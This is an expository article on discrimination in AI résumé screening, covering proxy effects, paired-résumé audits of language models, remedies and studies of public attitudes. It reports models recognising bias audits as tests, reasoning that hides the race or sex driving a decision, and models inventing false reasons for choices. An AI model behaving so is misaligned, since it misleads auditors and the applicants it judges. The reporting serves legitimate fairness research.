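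Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have a career gap. That makes 400 women and 100 men, so 80% of the applicants with a gap are women. A program that isn't given applicants' sex deducts ten points for a gap. This lowers the women's average score by four points (0.4 × 10) and the men's by one (0.1 × 10), so women as a group fall three points behind. The 600 women without a gap lose no points, and the 100 men with a gap lose the same ten points as the 400 women with one.

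A program can learn this penalty in two ways. If the firm's recruiters used to mark women down, a model trained on their decisions without data on applicants' sex will mark down whatever is common among women, including gaps. Adding sex to the model as a test would then shrink the penalty on gaps, because sex would account for the recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters instead disliked gaps in anyone's history, the penalty would stay the same whether or not the model included sex, and hiding applicants' sex more thoroughly would not help women.

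Combining clues can also make an applicant's sex easier to predict. In this pool, someone with a career gap is four times as likely to be a woman as a man. Suppose the résumé also lists a hobby three times as common among women as among men, and that within each sex the hobby is unrelated to career gaps. The odds that the applicant is a woman are then twelve to one, or about 92%.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

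Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from nameless résumés. They started with 100 résumés that another language model had written for real job adverts in Singapore. They made versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with men or women, and with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian people. With only the languages, Gemini scored 0.47 for sex on F1, a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with hobbies too. Ethnicity was easier to guess, with a score of about 0.97 from languages alone, which fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed them.

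An employer could respond by deleting the languages field. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether that would be enough to hide an applicant's background. The study used 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, with 31 versions of each, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed only in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests, which contained clues of varying strength to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Language models identified the right background about 76% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every model was always right with the most obvious clues, but accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models with the faintest. Many real résumés probably contain only faint clues, so how much an anonymised résumé reveals depends heavily on the model used.

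Software that helps people write résumés can add clues about the applicant's sex. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Several language models turned these into German résumés, 1,200 per model. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, for instance by changing *Beraterin*, a female consultant, to *Berater*. A simple statistical model using only word frequencies could still identify the sex of the deleted name for 88% of Gemini's résumés, 83% of ChatGPT's and 67% of those by Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three language models used more often for women. The statistical model's accuracy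 for ethnicity was close to chance.

The profiles contained no information about sex, so the models had introduced the difference in response to the name. An applicant can avoid this by leaving her name out when she asks a chatbot for help. Leininger and colleagues add that a recoverable signal is only a precondition for discrimination, because a screening model might never use it.

The evidence on whether models use such signals is mixed. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each résumé with the same résumé minus the added details, and allowed ties. On average, the win rates of the best-placed and worst-placed of the eight groups were about seven points apart. Chance alone would produce some gap, but it doesn't explain well why the models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with Chinese men usually first and Indian and Malay applicants towards the bottom. Some of the details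 may have been relevant, since a robotics club might suggest technical skill, but the order was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When only the language line differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested this way.

Chen and Xiao found almost no such effect. Their models could often tell an applicant's background, but any general difference between the scores for minority and Anglo versions of a résumé was below 0.13 points out of 100. The studies used different models, countries and clues, and Chen and Xiao had removed the language differences that mattered most in Singapore. Critics of blind screening are clearly right that a résumé without a name can reveal an applicant's group, but they have weaker evidence that current models treat people differently because of it.

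### The human baseline

Researchers measure discrimination by recruiters with a *paired-résumé audit*, in which they send employers identical applications under different names and count the replies. Because only the names differ, a consistent gap in replies must come from the names. In the classic American study, published by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, applicants with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

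In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They found a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Either figure can serve as a baseline for judging software.

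A paired-résumé audit measures only the effect of changing the applicant's name. Both résumés in a pair have the same career gap, so a ten-point penalty for gaps lowers both scores equally and the audit detects no difference. A program can pass the audit and still score women three points lower on average because they have career gaps more often than men.

### Fourteen language models

Early audits of language models had conflicting results. In 2023 Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or sex, while others found that models favoured women and minority applicants. Still others found that models preferred White names, as human recruiters do. In 2024, for example, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested retrieval systems, which convert résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. Résumés with White-associated names did significantly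 better than those with Black-associated names. More recent models behave differently, though people still cite this result as evidence about AI in general.

Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could. They took 6,006 American adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each of 14 models played an HR manager and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to call the applicant.

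GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It called only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names.

| Model | Gap in callback rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points for White names |
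| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 points for Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 points for Black names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 | 1.04 points each for Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 points for Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 points for Black names |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 points for Black names |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.40 points for Black names, weak evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 points for Black names, weak evidence |
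| GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-oss-120b, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B | No clear gap |

The evidence for Grok and Gemini is weak because, among 14 tests, one or two gaps of that size could easily arise by chance. The results for sex look similar, based on 13 of the models with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

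Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first overcorrected and has since improved. OpenAI's models fit that account, going from a gap favouring White names to a smaller one favouring Black names, and then to no gap. But the audit didn't cover how developers trained the models, and one model from 2023 can't represent a generation of models. A gap favouring Black or female applicants is still discrimination, because a man who loses an interview over his first name has the same complaint as a woman who does.

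### Audits in other settings

A preference for women also appears outside the United States. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 real American résumés into the standard Japanese format and submitted each to five models under 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Women's names also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

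In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested for caste discrimination in India by putting surnames from disadvantaged castes and tribes, and other surnames, on the same résumés. They found no significant difference overall in four open models, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. For a software job, one model scored the same résumé 55 out of 100 under the disadvantaged-group name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". In another case, a different model favoured the disadvantaged group by 23 points. The researchers picked these cases out afterwards, and the gaps ran both ways, so they suggest erratic scoring, which can still hurt an applicant, rather than bias against a caste. In a parallel test with names common among American ethnic groups, three of the models showed no significant differences and the fourth, Nemotron 3 Ultra, showed 29.

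Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, which are among the most recent to undergo a large audit. None of the 36 comparisons between groups planned in advance showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 points, well within the range of chance, when the models shortlisted 56% of applicants.

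Models might behave better in a study because they recognise it as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models candidates who differed only in name, then asked what the request had been for, without suggesting an answer. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, which lowered that rate to 2%. They still found no significant differences, so recognition doesn't explain the result.

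However, Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, and an employer's prompt may contain much more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no gaps in interview rates by race or gender. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, Mistral Small's gap between Black and White applicants went from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. Across models and prompts, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

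The models' explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. In one test, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. These models are older than those Vohra and Ravikiran tested, so newer ones may handle prompts containing company information better. But a vendor that has audited a model with a plain prompt can't assume the result will hold when a customer adds two pages about company values.

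### Tests that create a gap

An audit can also exaggerate bias. Suppose a model would score two equally good applicants 80.0 and 80.1. The difference is trivial, but if the model has to pick one of them, it may pick the second every time, which would look like total exclusion of the first.

Chen and Xiao ran into this problem when they made models choose between versions of the same résumé. The models selected minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo versions, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

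Other audits also found that the order of candidates matters, though not always in the same direction. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, being listed first of four raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any group difference they measured. In Roy and colleagues' test of résumé pairs, by contrast, all four models were more likely to choose the better résumé when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

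These results are a good reason to distrust audits that forbid ties, but forced choices can still do harm. An employer with 10,000 applicants for 100 posts has to choose between equal candidates. If its software does this using a slight preference for one group, that group will be selected at a higher rate. Shuffling the order of candidates would stop position from favouring any group, but it wouldn't remove the preference.

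### Do the scores track qualifications?

A model that treats all names alike could still be bad at picking staff. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had plus one, two or three more relevant qualifications. When the difference was one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in about 90% of pairs, GPT-5 in about 87% and Llama 3.3 70B in under half. When it was three, Claude and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. Most models' mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm than choosing the worse candidate if a person then looks at both.

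Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs of equally qualified candidates. The right answer was to decline to choose, but most models picked someone in more than a tenth of pairs. Some models gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. When forced to choose, the models picked White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

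An audit that records only yes-or-no answers may also miss differences that would matter in a ranking. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72 to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version. The audit by Gao and colleagues has this weakness because its models gave one-word answers.

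### Disability and age

Auditors have studied race and sex far more than disability or age. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested models on applicants who had the same sex, race, experience and qualifications but gave different answers to a voluntary question about disability. The models consistently favoured people who said they had no disability, even over people who declined to answer, so applicants couldn't protect themselves by withholding the information.

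Keeping applicants' answers to disability questions away from the model is an obvious improvement, and most British employers who ask such questions do this. But *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that this fails many disabled applicants, because other details can still reveal a disability. One such detail is a long absence from work, which may lower an applicant's score even if the model never connects it with illness.

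Age is harder to test with paired résumés than a name is, because a 60-year-old with the same work history as a 30-year-old would have a thirty-year gap. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, included age in a trial of an auditing method at the Indian arm of ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. They added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability to 100 invented candidates for five jobs, then ranked them with software that compares the text of résumés and job descriptions. For every signal, changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' tolerance. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, but one of them also flagged the neutral version, which had no signal. The trial is too small, and too close to the company's own business, to show that such software treats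 older applicants fairly.

### Comparing the remedies

The effect of a remedy depends on how the discrimination arises. An applicant's sex can affect their score through their name, through other details that the model uses to infer sex, or through a penalty for something more common among women, such as a career gap.

| Remedy | Effect of the name | Effect of inferred sex | Penalty on the gap itself |
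|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore sex | Unreliable | Unreliable | Stays |
| Deleting the name | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Deleting the gap as well | Goes | Weaker | Goes |
| Editing the model's representation of sex | Mostly goes | Mostly goes | Stays |
| Comparing selection rates | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |

Telling the model to ignore sex is the easiest remedy but the least effective. When Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed their models, in Japanese, to disregard names and sex completely, women's advantage went from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. Asking models to explain each decision doesn't reliably help either. When Tan and colleagues tried it, the gaps between groups grew slightly on average.

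Deleting the name removed almost all of the gap between the male and female résumés in the Japanese audit. This was inevitable because the two versions were identical apart from the name. The result confirms that the name had caused the gap, but it doesn't show whether deleting names would work for real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder had replaced the name. Even so, deleting names takes an employer little effort, and it stops both a consistent preference for one group and the erratic scoring that Roy and colleagues found.

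Deleting other proxies does more harm, because many of them also help show whether an applicant can do the job. Volunteering, for example, may show that someone can manage people. Chen and Xiao note that an employer can remove a languages field by rule, but can remove clues spread through ordinary sentences only by cutting whole passages. An applicant who led a Vietnamese youth association would then lose her best evidence of leadership.

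Karvonen and Marks left the résumé alone and changed the model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They averaged these lists for texts about Black and White applicants, took the difference between the averages, and so found a direction along which the lists vary with race. They found one for sex in the same way. If *v* is the list for a piece of text, *u* the direction, scaled to length one, and *b* the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited list is

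$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose texts about men average 4 along the sex direction and texts about women average 2. The edit sets every text to 3 along that direction and changes nothing else. The model then has little information left for telling men from women, although some may remain in other forms.

This edit reduced the gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also worked when the clue to race was a college instead of a name. Without the edit, the models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. An edit the researchers derived without college data removed most of that gap, which suggests the models had been inferring race from the college. After editing, the models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge.

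Of the remedies that act on the model or the résumé, editing the model's internals has the best evidence. An employer that rents a closed model can't make the edit because it has no access to those internals, although the model's developer could. Karvonen and Marks tested only race, as Black or White, and sex. The edit also wouldn't help a woman who loses ten points for a career gap if a man with the same gap would lose ten too.

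### Blind programs trained to produce equal results

A developer can also try to get equal results from a blind program. The training data include applicants' sex so that the training procedure can penalise any gap between the average results for men and women, but the finished program never sees anyone's sex. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this method achieves neither blindness nor demographic parity well.

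The career-gap pool shows why. Suppose a test understates women's ability by three points. A program that could see applicants' sex would add three points to every woman's score. A blind program has to reward something more common among women instead. If it adds ten points for a career gap, women gain four points on average and men gain one, so their average scores are now equal. But the 600 women without a gap get nothing, although the test understated their ability too, and 100 men get ten points they had no claim to. A woman without a career gap now ranks below an otherwise identical woman with one.

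Lipton and colleagues call this discrimination within a group, and show that it arises when other features partly reveal who belongs to the group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) cites a starker example, in which a program that gives weight to hair length favors long-haired men and disadvantages short-haired women, although hair length is unrelated to the work. Lipton and colleagues also found that such programs generally lose more accuracy than necessary to reach a given degree of parity.

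The objection is strong against using proxies to steer results while claiming to be blind. It doesn't apply to deleting a name, because nobody then trains the program to make up for the missing information. It also doesn't apply to an employer who stops penalizing employment gaps because they don't predict how well people work. That change also narrows the difference between men and women, but by correcting a mistake about who will do the job well.

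The main use of comparing results by group is to find such mistakes. A paired-résumé audit doesn't detect a ten-point penalty on employment gaps, but the penalty can show up as a lower selection rate for women. The employer then has to find out whether the cause is the penalty, something else in the program, or a smaller share of qualified applicants among the women who applied. To do this, the employer needs to know applicants' sex, even if the program doesn't use it.

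### When a person makes the final decision

People can follow a biased AI recommendation instead of correcting it, so the harm may remain even when, as employers often say, a recruiter makes the decision and not the software. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, had people choose between candidates with or without recommendations from an AI that favoured some races. Without the recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With them, they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace advice from language models.

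The 90% is a maximum, and few current models are as biased as the AI in such an experiment can be. But the participants had shown no racial preference themselves, so prejudice can't explain why they followed the software. Hiding names from the recruiter wouldn't necessarily help, because a recruiter who follows the ranking passes on its bias without knowing anyone's race. An employer that relies on human review therefore needs to count how often its recruiters overrule the software, and for which groups of applicants.

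## Do people object in principle or because of the harm they expect?

In the earlier career-gap example, a program that knew applicants' sex interviewed 200 women whom a blind program had rejected. Someone who thinks judging people by sex is wrong in itself will still object to the program that knew applicants' sex. Someone who objects because they expect women to lose out has no reason to object here, and may even prefer that program. Someone who cares about relevance will want to know whether sex helps predict who can do the job.

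These reasons support different criteria. The objection in principle supports blindness. Concern about harm supports comparing results by group, and allows a program to use an attribute when that protects the group at risk. Concern about relevance supports whatever inputs make the scores accurate. When a program marks women down, people may object for any of the three reasons, so counting complaints can't show which reason they hold. Researchers need cases where the reasons conflict.

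### The same rejection with a different explanation

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) kept the outcome the same and changed only the explanation. They had 209 US residents read about a technology firm's AI system that rejects a woman just out of college who applied to be a junior software developer. One version of the rejection email gives no reason, another says that she lacks the necessary experience, and the third says that the system decided this "because you are a woman". Participants rated the fairness of the decision from 0 to 6. The average rating for the gender explanation was 1.91 points lower than for no explanation and 2.50 points lower than for the experience explanation.

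Taylor loses the job in all three versions, so the outcome alone can't explain the difference in ratings. This is good evidence that people object to the use of sex itself. But the reason given for the rejection also changes what participants can infer about harm. An applicant without the necessary experience might not have deserved the job, whereas the woman rejected for her sex may have been the best candidate. A program that rejects one woman for her sex will presumably reject other women too. A participant who cared only about harm to women could therefore have given the same ratings.

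Two further experiments by the same team varied the outcome separately, in a medical setting. In the first, with 406 participants, a hospital's AI system classes Taylor as a non-critical patient and she waits eight hours. She then either gets medication from a doctor or dies of a heart attack. Averaged over both endings, the fairness rating was 1.66 points lower when the system cited her sex as the reason for its decision than when it gave no reason. The explanation affected fairness ratings more than whether Taylor lived or died, with effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.09 respectively on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

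Even here the two reasons overlap. Participants also rated the decision 1.10 points more harmful when the system cited Taylor's sex than when it gave no reason, although the endings were the same. Some people apparently regard discrimination as a harm in its own right. Illegality probably doesn't explain the low fairness ratings. In the second medical experiment, some of the 538 participants read about an African American patient with kidney failure, a condition for which doctors may lawfully consider race. They didn't rate the decision significantly fairer than did participants who read about discrimination by sex.

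### When blindness would hurt the group

If people object in principle to using demographic attributes, they should keep objecting even when ignoring those attributes hurts the people it is supposed to protect. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers tested this in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, in July 2020, with 1,009 people who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The study asked about pretrial risk rather than hiring. Participants read about tools that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial, and chose between a tool that ignored the defendant's race and one that used it. Half answered the same question about gender.

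A group of 126 participants made the choice without further information. Of those asked about race, 90% preferred the blind tool, and 76% strongly preferred it. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred the blind tool. These percentages are rough because each comes from only about 60 people.

Another 120 participants first read a short summary of what some experts think. The version about race said that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three earlier arrests don't mean that a Black man is especially dangerous. It said that a race-blind tool doesn't account for this and therefore overestimates the risk that Black defendants pose. The version about gender said that women are less likely than men to commit a violent crime after release, so a gender-blind tool overestimates the risk that women pose.

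The researchers scored answers from −3 (a strong preference for the blind tool) to 3 (a strong preference for the other tool). After participants read the passage, the average scores for both race and gender were close enough to zero that participants may have had no preference overall. The shift was clear for race but only just statistically significant for gender. Samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

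Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people treat blindness to race or gender as a rule of thumb for protecting disadvantaged groups, and will drop it when it fails to protect them. Some support comes from participants who saw numbers instead of the passage. They were told that the blind tool released half of each group, while the tool that used race or gender released between 30% and 70% of Black or female defendants. The more of these defendants the second tool released, the more participants supported it. When the race-based tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind one, participants gave almost the same answers as people who had no information. The researchers infer that people assume by default that using race will hurt Black defendants, but this inference is weaker, because anyone who objected in principle would also give the same answer in both cases.

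Besides warning of harm, the passage included an argument about accuracy, that the blind tool gets people's risk wrong. Many participants who preferred the race-based tool after reading it wrote that this tool would predict better, and almost nobody clearly cited the higher release rate for Black defendants. The numbers, shown without any argument about accuracy, were also less persuasive than the passage. Even when the race-based tool released 70% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones, average support for it stayed below the level that the passage had produced. Some participants may have disliked the new gap between the groups. But if expected harm to Black defendants were the whole explanation, release rates so favorable to them should have been at least as persuasive as two paragraphs of theory. The passage was also one-sided and called the blind tool discriminatory, and that label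 alone may have persuaded some people.

The researchers then asked everyone which of two arguments for a blind tool was closer to their own view: that it is wrong to categorise people by race or gender, or that doing so could lead to more Black or female defendants being detained. Only 25% of the people without extra information chose the argument about harm, compared with 32% of those who had it. The passage had a larger effect on people who chose the argument about harm, but it also made those who chose the principle more willing to accept the race-based or gender-based tool. Many of them seem to treat the principle as a strong presumption that a good enough reason can outweigh.

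Nyarko and colleagues describe an earlier survey about the same setting, in which 21% of 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers thought it fair for a pretrial tool to use race. When the question specified that race made the predictions more accurate, the share rose to 42%, still a minority. For gender, it rose from 26% to 55%. More accurate predictions could help or hurt Black defendants, so the increase for race is better evidence that people care about relevance than that they care about harm.

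In a 2020 study by Galen Harrison and colleagues, people generally preferred a bail tool that ignored race, even if it was less accurate for one group or led to unequal chances of bail. They were split only when the tool that used race would wrongly treat defendants as dangerous at the same rate in each group. That result is hard to explain if people want tools to ignore race only because of the effects.

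None of these percentages apply to hiring, because a court can release one more defendant without detaining another, but an employer with 60 interview places can't give one applicant a place without turning someone else away.

### A job labelling photographs of dogs

Estornell, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulated hiring experiment to test whether people object to inputs because applicants can't control them or because they seem irrelevant (*The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, 2024). The job was labeling dog photographs by breed, and all participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk.

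The team first asked 50 people about 13 pieces of information that an algorithm might use to hire photo labellers, including race, age, eyesight, arrest record and parents' income. Participants used five-point scales to rate how relevant each was, how much control a person has over it (volitionality) and how fair it would be to use it. Each extra point of relevance was associated with about 0.9 extra points of fairness. Ratings of control made no measurable difference to ratings of fairness. Participants thought applicants had the least control over race and age, yet they rated age and eyesight as the most relevant to the task.

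The researchers invented the three algorithms offered in the main experiment, along with their accuracy figures. Some participants saw figures with small gaps, and others saw large gaps.

| Algorithm | Information used | Accuracy, small gaps | Accuracy, large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance in a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | The same as 2, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

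Each of 114 "selectors" saw two of the algorithms and recommended one for hiring workers. They clearly preferred the more accurate one. They also rated Algorithm 3 as fairer than either of the others, although it used parents' income, which the first group had considered irrelevant and beyond a worker's control. It is less certain whether they thought Algorithm 2 fairer than Algorithm 1. Reminding selectors about fairness made no detectable difference. They seem to have reasoned, as a model's developer would, that parents' income must be relevant if it improves the predictions.

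The other 1,404 participants were workers who wanted the job. Each labelled ten photographs, supplied whatever details the assigned algorithm supposedly needed, and was then told whether it had chosen them, though the researchers actually hired at random. Workers rated how fair the procedure was, how justified the decision was and how satisfied they were. They also received a dollar, which they could share with the selector who had supposedly picked the algorithm. The researchers treated sharing as a sign of feelings that workers might not express in a survey.

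Workers who got the job responded similarly whichever algorithm they were assigned. Among rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures, those assigned to Algorithm 2 or 3 were more satisfied and more inclined to call the decision justified than those assigned to Algorithm 1. The researchers had expected the opposite, because only Algorithm 1 ignored things workers couldn't control. The difference in fairness ratings was not statistically significant.

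Without accuracy figures, rejected workers rated all three algorithms about the same, but fewer of them shared their dollar after a rejection by Algorithm 3. Showing the figures made workers more generous towards selectors who had chosen Algorithm 3 and less generous towards those who had chosen Algorithm 1. Even then, when the accuracy gaps were large, more workers shared after a rejection by Algorithm 2 than by the more accurate Algorithm 3. High accuracy therefore didn't fully persuade rejected workers that using their parents' income was fair. They seem to have wanted a connection to the job that they could see for themselves.

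Workers who reported poor eyesight, which counted against them, gave ratings about one point lower on all three questions than those with better eyesight. This difference was bigger than the one between hired and rejected workers. Older workers and those whose parents had low incomes were also at a disadvantage, but their ratings hardly differed from the rest. Perhaps people with poor eyesight knew that glasses would let them do the job perfectly well, though the experiment didn't test this.

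These results are evidence against the idea that people reject an input just because nobody chose it. They are much weaker evidence about race and sex, which Estornell and colleagues left out of the main experiment to avoid legal complications. Age is also a protected attribute, but people may accept its use for a task that depends on eyesight and still reject the use of race for any task. Race appeared in the 50-person survey only as one of 13 items in a correlation. Workers in the experiment also had little harm to worry about, because the job consisted of three more photographs for 50 cents.

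### Disliking the software itself

Some complaints about a hiring program that considers applicants' sex may be complaints about being judged by a program at all. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, asked 249 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine applying for a job that suited them. The description of the screening process didn't mention sex, race or any other demographic attribute. On a scale from 0 to 10, the process's average fairness rating was 7.95 when the hiring manager would screen the résumés, 4.97 when an algorithm would assist the manager, and 3.79 when the algorithm would screen them alone.

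People still disliked selection by an algorithm when it favoured them. In a second experiment, 272 people imagined learning that they had or had not been shortlisted. Among those shortlisted, the average fairness rating was 7.30 when a manager had chosen them and 5.11 when an algorithm had. People shortlisted by an algorithm didn't rate the process significantly fairer than people rejected by a manager. Two later experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues suggest this is because people think an algorithm can't recognise what is unique about them.

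Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found a similar reason in decisions about existing staff. They asked 199 people about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the fairness of the decisions 4.92 out of 7 when managers made them and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They believed the algorithm used more factors than the managers did but took less account of qualities such as leadership and potential.

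The gap was much smaller when Newman and colleagues surveyed 1,654 employees of a large university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. On average, the employees rated the process 3.52 if a human team made the decisions and 3.35 if an algorithm did. Ratings differed more by what the process emphasised, averaging 3.58 for qualities such as leadership skills and 3.30 for numbers such as hours worked. These employees knew that changes to personnel practices were coming, so their milder reaction is probably a better guide to how staff respond to a real proposal than that of online workers judging an imaginary company.

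The complaint that software can't appreciate an unusual career resembles "judge me, not my group", but removing sex from the inputs doesn't answer it. An applicant can make the same complaint about software that isn't given their sex. Expected harm can also make people like automation more. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, by Bigman, Yam and colleagues, found this effect in medicine, where algorithms may be less likely than doctors to make biased decisions.

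A survey that compares a human recruiter with a program that uses applicants' sex mixes objections to algorithms making the decision with objections to considering sex. The Taylor experiment avoids this problem because an AI system rejects Taylor in every version, and the dog-labelling experiment avoids it because all three options are algorithms.

### Outrage and motives

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did. Participants read about a technology company that received many applications from women for engineering jobs but hired almost none of them. An outside audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave women fewer stars than men.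 On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 at the specialist and 61 at the algorithm.

The first 240 participants showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers recruited more, for a final sample of 770. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a chance finding more likely, but five further studies also found less outrage at algorithms. Those studies covered discrimination by race and age as well as sex, and one had 1,503 British participants.

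The women in the story lost the same jobs whether the specialist or the algorithm screened them, so the harm doesn't explain why participants were more outraged by the specialist. The use of sex doesn't explain it either, since both marked women down for being women. Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to motive. Participants rated the specialist at 75 out of 100 for prejudice and the algorithm at 59, and the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers took these ratings into account. In another of their experiments, participants were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm when its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. This fits Eidelson's view that discrimination is wrong because it fails to respect people. That is an objection in principle, but it concerns the decision-maker's attitude more than the inputs.

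The blame ratings in the 2023 study by Lima and colleagues also fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame on the system's developer rose from 3.51 when no reason was given to 5.25 when Taylor's sex was cited, and blame on the firm that used the system rose from 3.91 to 5.07. Blame on the AI system itself hardly changed.

Other evidence conflicts with the claim about motive. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with a total of 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This is only a brief conference abstract, but Bigman also led the outrage research, so the disagreement isn't between rival teams. The finding that algorithms provoke less outrage is better established than the explanation for it.

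People can be less outraged by a biased program than by a biased recruiter and still think both are unfair. An average outrage of 61 is above the middle of the scale, and in a separate experiment with the same story, participants rated the algorithm 80 out of 100 for how discriminatory it was.

### An experiment that would separate the reasons

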